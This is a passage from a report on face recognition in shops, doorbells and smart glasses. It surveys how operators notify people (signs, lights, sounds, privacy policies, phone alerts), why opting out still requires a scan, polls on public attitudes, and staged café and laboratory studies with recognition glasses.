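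The signs also say that the purpose is to protect the safety and security of customers and staff, but they do not explain how scanning does this. Wegmans gave the press a clearer explanation. According to The Packer's *Wegmans Under Fire for Storing NYC Shoppers’ Facial Scans, Eyes, Voices*, the company said it uses the system only to identify people "flagged for misconduct".

Shoppers can learn almost nothing from the signs about how their data is stored or shared. The signs repeat the legal formula that the store "collects, retains, converts, stores or shares" biometric data. Because of the "or", the same words fit a shop that deletes a face in milliseconds and one that keeps it for ten years. The formula mentions sharing, but Wegmans said that it does not share the data with third parties. *Shoppers question biometric data collection at Brooklyn Wegmans* (Flaks, 2026) reported that the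 company had contradicted parts of its own sign. When it began piloting the technology, Wegmans had promised to delete shoppers' data, according to WABC's *Signs at NYC Wegmans stores say biometric data kept to increase security* (2026).

The Wegmans signs offer shoppers no choice except to leave. A careful reader would learn that the company scans faces, but not whether it keeps ordinary customers' face data or for how long.

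A shop could do much better in about 70 words:

> **[Shop name] uses face recognition at this door.** Our cameras measure the face of everyone who comes in and compare it with a list of people we have banned for violence or repeated theft. If you do not match, we delete your data at once. If you would rather not be scanned, you can call us from here on [telephone number] and we will bring your shopping out. Full details are on the sheet beside this sign and on our website.

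For most of this, a shop pays only for paper. Bringing the shopping out takes staff time, and few shops are likely to offer it unless a regulator insists.

### Entrance signs

A printed sign is cheap and needs no cooperation from the camera's maker, but people have to see it before the camera scans them, which is difficult at a private house. Ring's 4K doorbell can recognise a face from about 4 metres, so a notice beside the bell is too close to the camera. The owner would have to put it at the gate, or far enough down the path for visitors to read it before they come within range. If the door opens onto the pavement, the owner has nowhere to put one.

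Printed signs also do not inform people who cannot see them. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*, surveyed 90 people with visual impairments and 96 sighted people about twelve situations involving phones, smart glasses and security cameras. In each situation, 70% to 90% of respondents with visual impairments said they could seldom or never tell whether a camera was capturing them. In the situations without smart glasses, 70% to 90% of sighted respondents said they could tell at least sometimes. The survey asked about cameras, but someone who cannot see a camera will not see a printed notice next to it.

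### Lights and sounds

Many home cameras have a small indicator light. *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy* (Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual code, in which no light means the camera is off, a steady light means it is on, and a pulsing light means the owner is watching live. A visitor cannot tell from these signals whether the camera is identifying faces.

The most detailed recent figures on indicator lights come from research on glasses with built-in cameras, where the same problem is more acute. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 people in China who wore such glasses or might do so, and 293 potential bystanders. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought the recording light was sufficient. Both groups complained that it is too small, disappears in bright light, means nothing to people who do not know the product, and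 can be covered by the wearer. The researchers had first shown everyone where the light was and explained what it meant. Passers-by get no such explanation and would probably find the light even less useful.

They also asked which other kinds of notice people wanted, and respondents could choose several.

| Kind of notice | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A more visible light or display | 60.8% | 47.4% |
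| An alert on nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer tells people | 34.5% | 59.7% |
| The existing light is enough | 6.1% | 18.5% |

The wearers preferred to tell people aloud, which leaves the wearer in control of whether anyone finds out. The bystanders preferred signals that do not depend on the wearer choosing to tell them. The bystanders were recruited from university mailing lists and answered questions about imagined situations, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the exact percentages.

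Sound also reaches blind people and anyone looking the other way. But people who approve of it in a questionnaire can dislike it in use. Wang and colleagues also interviewed ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer. One wearer called a loud announcement during photography "so awkward".

An earlier American survey found similarly mixed reactions. Thakkar, He and colleagues (2022), in *It would probably turn into a social faux-pas*, asked 136 users of smart-home devices and 123 bystanders about four ways of learning what the devices do with data: a dashboard in the home, an app, a coloured light and a talking speaker. *Informing the Design of Privacy Awareness Mechanisms in Smart Homes* (Thakkar, Huang and Yao, 2022) breaks down the answers by group. Bystanders liked the speaker because it spared them from confronting their host. Both groups found the speaker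 effortless, but also annoying, intimidating and not very informative. They found the light unobtrusive and easy to understand, but it told them little, and some bystanders found it a psychological burden.

The devices in that survey reported on internet traffic, for example that a television was sending out a lot of data. A message about face recognition can be shorter and more useful, because "this doorbell identifies visitors" needs no further explanation. The message would have to play when the doorbell detects movement, before the software measures a face. In a busy shop, a spoken message would either repeat so often that customers and staff stopped noticing it or play so seldom that many people missed it.

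### Privacy policies

A privacy policy can contain everything Article 13 requires, so it is a reasonable second layer of notice. It is a very poor first layer because visitors cannot look up a doorbell's policy until they know the doorbell is there and who made it.

Even a visitor who found the maker's policy would usually learn little. Liu and colleagues checked whether the policies of 20 leading doorbell and camera brands gave people who are not customers a practical way to find out about the recording, object to it or seek redress. None did so fully, eight did so in part, including Ring, Google Nest and Arlo, and twelve did not do so at all. Most of the partial scores reflect sentences that make the owner responsible for telling people. Netatmo, a French brand, tells its customers that they "must inform" their visitors about the cameras but, like the others, gives them little help in doing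 so. The researchers suggest that makers put notice stickers in the box, a cheap step that would at least prompt owners to tell people.

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the privacy policies and the workings of 49 apps from companies in mainland China, 36 of which could operate cameras. Every policy disclosed that the company collected biometric data, including face data. Nineteen apps had some provision for sharing data or devices with other members of the household, but none covered visitors, neighbours or passers-by. No app notified people without an account or asked for their consent at any stage.

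The average policy was 15,623 Chinese characters long, which He and colleagues estimate would take an adult 53 to 71 minutes to read. A courier whose round included ten camera brands would need about ten hours to read all their policies.

These two reviews covered what companies write and what their apps display. They did not measure whether owners tell visitors anyway.

### Alerts on visitors' phones

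A camera could instead broadcast a radio signal that makes nearby phones display a message. The message could name the operator, link to the full policy and appear in any language the phone supports, and blind visitors could hear it with a screen reader. The EDPB similarly suggests that operators add their cameras to mapping apps.

Wang and colleagues interviewed twenty people about four ways of signalling that a camera is recording. The participants rated this idea highest for protecting privacy, at 5.05 out of 7, and lowest for social acceptability, at 3.45. One asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" Another expected phone makers to block the idea.

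Pierce and colleagues showed a design for an app that warns of nearby cameras to 11 people, including a pet sitter, a house-sitter and a frequent Airbnb guest. One wanted to download it at once. Another thought it would be useful in a rented flat, where a hidden camera would be a shock, but less useful in shops, where people already expect cameras. But that participant was thinking of ordinary cameras, and an alert limited to face recognition would tell shoppers something they could not assume.

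Phone alerts need a common signal that every camera maker sends and every phone can read. They don't reach anyone whose phone is off or left at home, and on a street full of doorbell cameras people would soon start dismissing them.

### Telling guests in person

Unlike a sign or light, a host can tell guests about the face recognition before they arrive, answer their questions and turn it off. A text message is enough: "Our doorbell recognises faces and keeps pictures of visitors. I can turn it off on Saturday if you'd rather."

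Hosts may still avoid the subject. One participant in Pierce and colleagues' study wanted inconspicuous cameras because explaining them to guests made him uncomfortable, though he also thought owners should make such conversations normal. Guests also have reasons to keep quiet. Thakkar and colleagues found that bystanders consider their relationship with the owner and who has power over whom. A friend can ask a host to turn a camera off more easily than a cleaner can ask an employer.

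Pierce and colleagues designed a temporary guest account that shows visitors where the cameras are and, if the owner allows it, lets them turn some off. All 11 participants liked the idea of sharing access with guests. Several thought that being offered an account would reassure guests even if they never used it. The study was small, and the design existed only on paper. It would also not help people who come to the door uninvited, such as couriers.

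### Why opting out usually requires a scan

A notice gives people a real choice only if they can refuse the scan and still do what they came for. When an operator relies on its own legitimate interests, European law lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation, even as they enter. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an operator without compelling reasons to refuse an objection must be able to immediately stop the camera from processing the person's data, or must control the area closely enough to get people's approval before they go in.

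Shops have difficulty exempting people from face recognition, because the system must scan a face to recognise someone who has opted out. Suppose that a customer, Omar, asks a shop not to scan him, and the shop adds his face to a list of people to ignore. On his next visit, the system detects his face, computes a template and compares it with that list. It then recognises Omar and discards the result.

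Omar may also be worse off than before. The shop deletes other shoppers' templates within moments if they match nothing, but it now has to keep his permanently. If he wears a cap, the system may fail to recognize him and compare him with the watchlist anyway. The shop also objects that a known thief could ask to be ignored too.

Such a list would be more useful on a doorbell that stores strangers' faces. If Ring had one, the software could recognise Dan the courier and save no photo or record of his visit, instead of creating a new profile after each deletion. But to recognise him, Ring would still have to keep his face template in every account from which he wanted to be deleted.

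### Ways round the opt-out problem

The simplest solution is to switch off the camera rather than try to single out a person. Pierce and colleagues designed an indoor camera with a motorised white shutter that a nanny or pet sitter could close by tapping the rim. All 11 participants found the shutter a convincing sign that the camera could not see. Some said they did not trust indicator lights, and an installer had told one participant that he could tamper with them. The shutter protects everyone in the room equally, so it needs no face data. However, guests can use it only if the owner lets them, and it does not visibly block the microphone.

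Operators can also ban recognition in particular places. In the interviews by Wang and colleagues, the best-rated idea for privacy was software that stops smart glasses recording in sensitive places such as changing rooms. The wearers rated it 6.0 out of 7 and the researchers 6.8. Glasses need accurate indoor positioning for this, which GPS cannot provide, but fixed cameras don't because they stay in one place. A shop can leave recognition off at one entrance if it accepts that people on its watchlist may use that door.

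Three other proposals try to keep recognition running for some people and spare the rest.

#### Recognising only people who enrolled

If a gym wants to recognise only members who signed up, but its camera measures every face to find them, it has the same consent problem as the hotel that scanned all its guests to find VIPs. The system needs some other signal that a member is present, such as a button, a card or the member's phone. It must also keep other people out of the camera's view while it scans, for instance with a separate lane, and give them another way in. At a front door, the software could wait until a household member's phone is nearby, but a courier who arrived at the same moment would still be in view.

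This approach suits convenience, where people want the system to recognise them. It cannot work for a watchlist, because thieves do not enrol.

#### Blurring everyone else

Software can find and blur a face without identifying the person, so a camera that blurs everybody needs no face templates. If the owner wants to see family members clearly and strangers blurred, the software must compare every face with the family's templates. It therefore measures strangers' faces even though the owner sees them blurred.

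Blurring also conflicts with the main reason for buying a security camera, which is to get a clear picture of a burglar. A system could keep a locked original, and Pierce and colleagues imagined an Airbnb host unmasking the video after a guest brought too many people and repeatedly broke the rules. The guest's protection would then depend on the host's restraint and the maker's rules for unlocking. Wang and colleagues' interviewees rated automatic blurring 5.4 to 5.6 out of 7 for privacy, but they noted that it drains a small device's battery and that the people it protects never learn of it.

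#### Registries of preferences

Pierce and colleagues showed their participants another design, "Do Not Facetrack", which would let people require other owners' cameras to blur them. Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, in which online platforms alert registered people when their faces appear in uploaded pictures. Both work like Omar's list on a much larger scale, because people who want to avoid face recognition must first register their face. Someone then has to guard the resulting database, which one researcher in the interviews called "an extremely dangerous dataset".

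Having a person's phone broadcast "do not scan me" avoids a central database. The system can then detect that somebody nearby objects, but not which face is theirs. It could stop recognising everyone until the phone has gone, but then any thief with the app could disable a shop's system. Otherwise it needs a way to connect the phone to a face, and the obvious way is for the phone to send a template of its owner's face. A visible badge would avoid this problem, because software can detect a badge without measuring a face. Some interviewees thought that badges and hand signals put the work on the wrong person, and one compared them to victim-blaming.

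All these signals work only if camera makers choose to obey them or a law compels them to, and a person in front of a camera cannot tell by looking whether it obeys the signal.

### Testing whether people notice a sign

The studies of notice mostly asked people what they thought of a method. An operator can also take the more basic step of measuring how many people notice its sign. Suppose a shop believes 30% of customers notice its present sign and hopes that a larger one by the door handle will raise this to 45%. It puts up one sign on some days and the other on the rest, and an interviewer stops people as they leave to ask whether they noticed the sign.

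To find out whether visitors noticed a face recognition sign, an interviewer should first ask what notices they saw on the way in, without mentioning faces, and count only those who can describe the sign as having noticed it. If the question is "Did you see our face recognition sign?", some people who missed it will say yes to be helpful. A second question can test whether visitors understood the sign, for example by asking what the shop does with the face of someone who is not on its list.

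The number of interviews depends on the risk of error the shop accepts. At the usual 5% significance level, it has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a difference when the signs are equally good, which corresponds to 1.96 in the calculation. With 80% power, it has a four in five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which corresponds to 0.84. The two noticing rates average 0.375 and differ by 0.15.

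1. Multiply 1.96 by the square root of 2 × 0.375 × 0.625. The result is 1.342.
2. Multiply 0.84 by the square root of (0.30 × 0.70) + (0.45 × 0.55). The result is 0.568.
3. Add the two results and square the sum: 1.910² = 3.648.
4. Divide by the square of the difference: 3.648 ÷ 0.0225 = 162.2.

After rounding up, the shop needs 163 people for each sign, or 326 in all. It would expect about 49 people in the first group and 73 in the second to describe the sign.

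The calculation assumes that answers are independent, but customers interviewed on the same day share the same weather, crowds and interviewer. If the shop interviews 20 people a day and their answers have a slight correlation of 0.02, it should multiply the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38. It then needs 225 people per sign, which takes twelve days of interviews for each.

Smaller improvements take far more people to detect. To tell 30% from 35%, the shop would need nearly 1,400 people per sign, even without the adjustment. It would do better to test a very different notice, such as a sign across the whole door or a member of staff who tells people. Even if the new sign reaches 45%, more than half the customers will still walk in without noticing it.

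## What people say about face scanning when they are asked

Researchers find out whether people mind face scanning by asking them, through opinion polls, written scenarios and, less often, questions sent to their phones during the day. Counting how many customers notice a shop's sign does not show whether they mind the scan.

### Polls, scenarios and questions on the phone

Opinion polls ask short questions of a sample that resembles the population, so the results can describe a whole country. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Research on Privacy Concerns and Use of Personal Information* (2026) covers 1,245 New Zealand adults, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But when a question about face recognition in shops is only one line long, respondents have to imagine who is on the watchlist and what happens to everyone else's data.

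Researchers supply those details in written scenarios and vary them on purpose. For *A First Look into Users’ Perceptions of Facial Recognition*, Seng, Al-Ameen and Wright (2021) recruited 314 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The study, run in 2019, used 35 scenarios based on news reports, in eight contexts that ranged from unlocking a phone to boarding a flight. Each participant read 14 scenarios in random order, each from a different setting, and rated them for usefulness and comfort on a seven-point scale.

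One setting was a shop that tracks its customers, and the researchers wrote three versions of it. The shop gave no reason in the first, wanted to tell customers about deals on things they liked in the second, and wanted to prevent shoplifting and violence in the third. Each person who rated the shop read one version, chosen at random, so a clear difference in the ratings would come from the stated reason and not from differences between the people. The groups were small, though. About 259 people rated each of the 17 settings, which leaves about 86 for each version of the shop. They also rated it on a computer rather than while shopping.

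Experience sampling questions people while they are in the kind of place being studied. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, had 123 people install an Android app that followed their location for ten days. When someone arrived at a shop, gym, church or other suitable place, the app sent a short questionnaire about one way cameras there might plausibly analyse video. In a shop, the scenario might be software that looks for known shoplifters, or software that reads customers' reactions to the goods. Participants earned 25 cents for each questionnaire answered within 15 minutes and 10 cents for one answered within an hour. Every evening they explained their answers in a web survey.

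The study collected responses to 2,328 scenarios, about 19 per person. The researchers varied the purpose, whether the software identified people or only counted them, how long the operator kept the data and whether it shared the results. Many participants expected surveillance in public spaces but knew little about the other uses, some of which made them particularly uncomfortable.

Participants in this study had to imagine the software, but not the place. The study also left out anyone who dislikes tracking enough to refuse an app that logs their location, so the participants were probably more relaxed about tracking than the average person.

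Zhang, Feng and Sadeh (2021), in *Facial Recognition*, also analysed what participants wrote and interviewed ten of them. Participants worried about accuracy and bias, about what the software might infer, and about the "dragnet effect" of so many cameras together. A poll about one shop will miss that last worry, because a person can accept each camera separately and still object to there being so many.

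### Recent polls on shops and doorbells

Most polls from 2025 and 2026 concern shops. In Britain, The Harris Poll UK asked about repeat offenders (*Brits demand tougher crackdown as shoplifting surges*). VoCoVo, which sells communication equipment to retailers, asked about AI tracking (Smethurst, 2026, *Shoppers worry over AI monitoring as retailers ramp up in-store tracking*). Its sample was small, at 503 consumers (Retail Technology Innovation Hub, *Shoppers react to AI monitoring as retailers ramp up in-store tracking efforts*). The analytics firm GlobalData asked whether security measures put people off (Twice, *High Tech Security Measures Could Repel Shoppers*).

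The two American polls are Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) and a survey by SCAYLE, an online-retail software company, reported in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Many US shoppers uneasy about AI tools like facial recognition*.

| Country and date | Publisher | Sample | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2025 | SCAYLE | Over 1,500 shoppers | AI tools that retailers use | 32% uneasy about face recognition |
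| US, August 2025 | Morning Consult | 2,202 registered voters | Face recognition in general | 48% support it |
| UK, August 2025 | GlobalData | 2,000 people | Face recognition in shops | It would deter 35% |
| UK, January 2026 | VoCoVo | 503 consumers | AI that tracks shoppers for security | 59% unhappy |
| New Zealand, March 2026 | Office of the Privacy Commissioner | 1,245 adults | Face recognition in shops to identify people | 47% concerned |
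| UK, 2026 | The Harris Poll UK | 1,000 adults | Face recognition and AI that alert staff to repeat offenders | 77% support it |

Support is highest where the question mentions repeat offenders. Where it concerns the respondents' own shopping, between a third and three-fifths object.

Only two of these polls show a trend. American support for face recognition in general rose from 42% in 2019 to 48% in 2025. Support is now 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from six.

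In New Zealand, concern about face recognition in shops also rose by six points, but in a single year, from 41% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. *Facial Recognition in Supermarkets* (Defsec, 2025) contrasted the 41% figure with the government's delight at the regulator's approval of the supermarket trial. *New survey released by Privacy Commissioner reveals New Zealanders’ facial recognition concerns* (Dynon, 2024) reported that around half of respondents were concerned in 2024. Concern has returned to roughly that level, so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

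Australia has had the most prominent legal cases but does not appear to have a comparable poll from 2025 or 2026. CHOICE surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2022, mainly about whether they knew that shops used face recognition.

There appears to be no published poll on doorbells that recognise faces in any of the four countries. SecurityInfoWatch's *More Cameras, Fewer Fears* reports that 84% of Americans would feel safer if their neighbours had cameras, but that question covers ordinary cameras and is likely to make people think about burglars rather than a neighbour storing their faces. In New Zealand, 40% were concerned about internet-connected devices, home appliances and vehicles, a category much broader than doorbells. The closest comparison is a 2019 Pew Research Center question about tracking who enters and leaves apartment buildings, which only 36% of Americans found acceptable, Business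 Recorder (2019) reported.

### What changes people's answers

#### Purpose

Among the well-measured factors, the stated purpose of the scanning makes the largest difference. *From Identification to Identity Theft* (Kugler, 2019), a study by an American law professor, used two nationally representative samples. Kugler asked one of them about 18 uses of biometrics, and 59% approved of a shop scanning for known bad actors, but 74% were uncomfortable with a shop using face recognition to track what customers looked at and bought.

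Those percentages add up to 133, so at least 33 percent of the respondents accepted scanning for offenders but disliked it for marketing. The same cameras could do both, so people who approve of a security system are relying on a promise about its use that they cannot check in the shop.

Explaining the purpose of face scanning can make people more comfortable with it. Participants in the study by Seng and colleagues were more comfortable with tracking at a public event when the scenario gave safety and law enforcement as the reason. They were also more comfortable with personalised service in a library than with targeted adverts at a petrol station, but both the place and the purpose differ in that comparison, so it cannot show which mattered more.

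PolicyBristol's *Generational attitudes to facial recognition* describes interviews with 80 people in Italy in 2021, who read scenarios in which shops collected data from their faces. All age groups were reluctant to agree, but some people would in return for a benefit. Those born before 1980 wanted discounts or loyalty schemes, and younger people wanted faster payment and a better choice of products.

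#### Who runs the system

People generally trust public bodies and banks with face recognition more than they trust shops or technology companies. In June 2026, Face Int UK published a poll of 2,000 British adults in which 81% favoured its use at borders, 73% its use by police and security forces, and 71% its use by banks for identity checks. *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reports weaker support for its use by shops. In the American poll by Morning Consult, majorities approved of its use by the police, airport security and banks, but only 37% approved of social media companies using it.

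The New Zealand survey asked how much people trusted different organisations with their personal information, explicitly including facial images. Of the respondents, 31% had high or very high trust in government agencies, 27% in New Zealand businesses and 11% in overseas businesses. A New Zealander who accepts the cameras at the local supermarket may therefore feel differently about a friend's doorbell if an American company holds the data.

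Most American adults also want limits on face monitoring by the government. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June poll of 1,003 American adults, 52% said that the government may monitor a citizen's face in public only when that person is under criminal investigation, 26% said that it never may, and 9% said that it always may. Live face recognition scans everyone, so it cannot meet the condition that the 52% set.

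#### Control over the data

People are most at ease when they start the scan themselves. In Kugler's survey, 71% were comfortable with using a fingerprint to unlock a smartphone, and most American voters in 2025 approved of face recognition on phones and tablets. A phone's owner can decide whether to enrol and can turn the feature off, while a shopper can do neither. Scanning on phones and in shops also differs in convenience, so the difference in comfort cannot be attributed to control alone. Participants in the study by Seng and colleagues said control over their facial data was one of the things they considered, and 82% of New Zealanders want more control and choice over their personal information in general.

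Kugler also asked people who were uncomfortable with biometric collection to explain why. Most mentioned data security and identity theft, but large majorities also found the collection invasive, disliked that companies could track them in public, or worried about where it would lead. He uses these answers to question the view of some American courts that identity theft is the only harm, which would mean that a company harms nobody as long as it keeps the data safe.

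The answers mean that deleting unmatched faces immediately would address most of the worry about data theft and tracking in shops, but not the objection to having one's face measured at all.

#### Consent

Many participants in the study by Seng and colleagues worried about their individuality and autonomy if cameras scanned them without notice and explicit consent. This evidence is weaker than the findings about the purpose of scanning because it comes from people's explanations. Neither Seng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared matching scenarios in which the operator did and did not ask permission, so their studies don't show how many points a request for consent would add to people's comfort ratings.

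People's preferences about notices also change with experience. Participants in the ten-day phone study changed theirs as they realised how many notifications they would get if they asked for all of them. A single poll question about whether people want to be informed, to which nearly everyone says yes, cannot detect this change.

#### Country and community

National comparisons are much less certain, because pollsters in different countries ask different questions. Most American voters approve of face recognition in schools, while the British poll found less support for its use in schools than by police or banks. That difference may be real, or it may come from the questions.

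Differences within one country are easier to establish. In the New Zealand survey, 55% of Māori were concerned about face recognition in shops, compared with 46% of everyone else. The survey included extra Māori respondents, 428 in all, to make such comparisons more reliable. Auckland residents were also more concerned than average, at 56%. Among Māori, 58% worried that the technology is biased, and the regulator has the same doubt about software trained overseas. In the United States, Pew found in 2019 that about three-fifths of white adults but 43% of black adults trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly. A national average can therefore hide much stronger objections among the people most likely to be affected by a wrong match.

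### Visitors to other people's homes

Visitors are harder to study than shoppers, and the best-known interviews left out cameras and voice assistants because earlier work had covered them. *You just can't know about everything* (Marky, Prange and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 21 people in Germany aged 18 to 28, most of them students. The interviewers asked them to imagine visiting a friend's flat, a slightly familiar place such as a waiting area, and a new place such as a holiday rental. Each place had a smart vacuum cleaner, a fridge that reorders food and automatic lights.

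The place and the visitor's relationship with the owner affected what people would share more than the device did. Visitors wanted much the same privacy as owners, but they lacked the information to judge what a device collected and had no way to express a preference. Even participants with technical backgrounds found it hard to tell whether a device was recording anything about them or how much of the room it covered, and most guests would probably find it harder.

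Seven of the 21 people asked said they generally behave differently around such devices. One visited a friend less often because of them. Another brought up surveillance cameras unprompted and expected to behave differently near one.

According to Marky and colleagues, a visitor who dislikes a device can stay away, have it switched off and risk tension with the owner, or put up with it. Only putting up with it avoids both an awkward conversation and missing the visit. So a host can learn very little about what guests think of a doorbell from the fact that they have never complained about it.

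The interviews explain why people keep quiet, but not how common this is. The 21 participants were young, technically minded Germans, who do not represent visitors in general. A camera that identifies people may also bother them more than a fridge does.

### Why the answers can mislead

Two New Zealand polls from 2024 show how much answers depend on the question. In the regulator's survey of 1,200 people, around half were concerned about face recognition in shops. Foodstuffs North Island commissioned a poll of 1,007 people as part of its trial. The company's *New research finds New Zealanders support use of facial recognition* reports that 66% would accept it even if it reduced harm only minimally. Acceptance rose to 79% if harm fell by 0.7% and to 89% if it fell by 10%, while 6% would never accept it.

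The regulator asked people how they felt about the technology, while the retailer asked what they would put up with in return for a benefit they were told to assume was real. Both results can be true, because someone can be concerned about the technology and still accept it for the benefit.

The sponsors and samples also differed, but the regulator's 2026 survey suggests that they are not the whole explanation. All 1,245 respondents answered both kinds of question. Of these, 47% were concerned about face recognition in shops and 62% were willing to see more use of surveillance and other intrusive technologies to reduce theft, so at least 9% gave both answers. Māori respondents were more concerned than others about face recognition in shops but about equally willing to accept more surveillance, which also suggests that the two questions measure different things.

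Facewatch commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,133 people, in which 65.6% said they would let retailers use face recognition to prevent theft and antisocial behaviour, Forecourt Trader reported. YouGov is a reputable pollster, but whoever pays for a poll chooses the questions and decides which results to publicise. The question included the benefit but not the fact that the cameras scan every customer.

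Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect on facial recognition to fight theft* reports that Sainsbury's launched its trial alongside its own survey, in which close to two-thirds of its customers backed using the technology to identify repeat offenders. Campaigners also quote the numbers that suit them. When a British consumer survey found that shoppers objected, a legal officer at Big Brother Watch told The Grocer this was "no surprise".

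A sponsor's interest does not always predict the result, however. VoCoVo sells to retailers, and it published the finding that most shoppers were unhappy.

Answers also depend on what else people are asked about. The Harris respondents who supported face recognition also answered questions about intimidation, weak policing and punishments for shoplifters. In the SCAYLE survey, face recognition was one of several AI tools, so the 68% who did not say it made them uneasy may have disliked something else more or had no opinion.

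Many respondents also know little about what they are judging. In the VoCoVo poll, 57% did not know that shops use AI for security. SBS's *Creepy and invasive* reports that more than three in four respondents to CHOICE's 2022 Australian survey did not know that retailers were using face recognition. Police use is far better known. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 95% of Britons have heard of it. People who know the technology mainly from police vans may picture a search for wanted criminals when a pollster asks about their supermarket.

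Finally, people often do less than they say they would. Kugler's respondents said they would pay more for services, or give up benefits, to keep their biometric data private, but none had to pay anything. In New Zealand, 66% said they would consider changing providers over poor privacy practices, while 49% agreed that protecting their data is too much effort.

GlobalData's 35% has the same weakness. According to Retail Times, the figure combines people who said they would not buy at all with people who said the cameras would deter them or greatly affect their habits. Sainsbury's would probably not have gone from two stores with face recognition to more than 55 in under a year if a third of customers had stopped coming, although customers who have not noticed the cameras cannot be deterred by them.

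## What people do when they find out they have been scanned

Customers who notice the cameras can leave, complain, cover their faces or carry on shopping, but researchers have seldom observed which they do. The evidence comes from staged scans, observations of systems already in use, and cases in which the public learned of a system by accident. People in staged studies have agreed to take part, so the scan rarely comes as a complete surprise. Accidental discoveries involve no such agreement, but nobody was measuring people's behaviour beforehand.

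### Glasses that named people in a café

*Why Do You Know That About Me?* (Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht, 2026), the most realistic staged study, had people meet strangers who could read about them through ordinary-looking glasses. It involved 54 people, 45 of them students, in a New Zealand café that stayed open to the public. A camera in the glasses sent pictures to a server, which recognised the face and returned a short text. The wearer saw it about two seconds later.

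In a five-minute session, the researchers first filmed each participant's face to train the software. They explained that they would use the pictures to look participants up online, and that anyone could withdraw. The researchers then submitted a photograph of each person to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face on the web, and wrote a description from the results. Participants had also described themselves in up to 80 characters.

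For the main session, participants came back in groups of six. Everyone first wore the glasses for three minutes and saw only one another's names. The researchers call this the Kantian condition, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules that everyone could follow. In the unequal exchange that followed, two people in each group played paying subscribers, two had a free version of the service, and two had no glasses.

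| Role | What they saw about paid users | What they saw about free users | What they saw about people without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid user | The person's own description, and web findings | Web findings | Web findings |
| Free user | The person's own description | Web findings | Nothing |
| No glasses | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

For ten minutes the six mingled in the café, looking for a partner for a pub quiz. They knew the rules in the table, but they did not know that some customers were actors, that the researchers had enrolled the actors and most of the café's staff in advance, or that the web findings came from a prepared file instead of a live search. They learned all this afterwards by email. Nine of the ten café employees had agreed to be enrolled, with real or invented details.

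The glasses used a prepared file, so they never looked up ordinary customers on the web. But the software still had to measure a customer's face, as a shop's software does, before it could label them "Unknown".

The researchers then interviewed each group and sorted what people said into five themes.

The first was how people present themselves. Participants wanted to write their own descriptions because information found on the web can be old, wrong or embarrassing. One trans participant thought displaying pronouns would be really helpful. But participants distrusted descriptions that other people had written about themselves, because paying users could use them to deceive.

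The second theme was inequality between the roles, and people described what they had actually done in response. A woman without glasses struggled to make conversation because others knew about her and she could not reciprocate. Free users drifted towards other people with glasses, since their glasses showed information only about those people. One free user said his glasses must have frozen because "most people are coming up Unknown". Some wearers tried to make up for their advantage by saying more about themselves, while others revealed only part of what they had read. A paying user called his own position creepy: "You have no idea who I am."

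The third theme was control. Participants wanted the system to ask people before looking them up, and several wanted to limit it to reminding wearers of the names of people they had already met. Participants expected the public to start covering their faces if the makers ignored these wishes.

Fourth, the researchers asked whether the glasses differed from searching for someone on a phone. Some participants saw no difference because the information was public anyway, but most disagreed. Someone who takes out a phone has decided to search, needs a minute or so, and does it where the other person can see and object.

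The last theme was how manners would change. A participant without glasses described strangers who opened by congratulating her on an award and told her nothing about themselves. Others expected people to post less online, or to avoid strangers whose details put them off. Participants found the glasses easiest to accept at a conference where everyone had agreed to wear them.

These accounts come from group discussions, and the researchers deliberately did not count how many people held each view. Participants' questionnaire scores differed between the names-only and unequal conditions, with a small effect. But the names-only condition always came first, lasted a third as long and took place away from the café, and any of these differences could explain the result. Scores did not differ detectably between the roles, although people without glasses sounded more uncomfortable in the interviews.

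Perera and colleagues propose two principles for future glasses. The first is symmetry, which means wearers would receive information about others only in proportion to what they disclose themselves. The second is consent, which means the system would ask for explicit permission before showing anything about anyone. They argue that this would let people stay out without being at a disadvantage. That seems optimistic, because someone who shares nothing would still learn nothing while everybody else in the room exchanged information. The consent principle also shares a problem with opt-out lists, because checking whether someone has consented requires scanning them. Symmetry cannot work for a shop's watchlist, because a manager may know that a customer was once accused of theft, while the customer gets no equivalent information about the manager.

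### Whether it helps to know what others can see

*Don't look at me like that* (Perera, Regenbrecht and colleagues, 2025), an earlier laboratory study by much the same team, separated being scanned from knowing about it. The researchers seated 50 people, mostly students, in pairs and gave each pair three or four minutes to decide which of the two should go to a pub quiz. Both wore glasses that displayed facts about the other. The glasses only detected that a face was present. The researchers knew who would sit opposite whom and had loaded the right text beforehand.

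Participants had supplied the facts themselves. They had also chosen how much to share and how much they wanted to see, from a name alone to their job, hobbies and home town. Each person then had three conversations, with a new partner each time:

- Both saw the same amount, and the glasses told them so.
- Each saw as much as they had asked for, whatever they were willing to share, and the glasses showed which facts the partner could see.
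- Each again saw as much as they had asked for, but nothing indicated what the partner could see.

The last conversation was the only one in which people did not know how exposed they were. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in ratings of the partner's trustworthiness, the participant's control over the conversation or the technology's acceptability. This is weak evidence that ignorance or discovery had no effect, because the trust and control questionnaires gave inconsistent measurements and everyone knew that the glasses displayed something.

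In the interviews, some people found the indicator useful because they could adjust what they said. Most thought knowing was not enough, because they could not change what the other person saw. One person interviewed about recording alerts for smart glasses made the same complaint.

### A screen in Melbourne that judged faces

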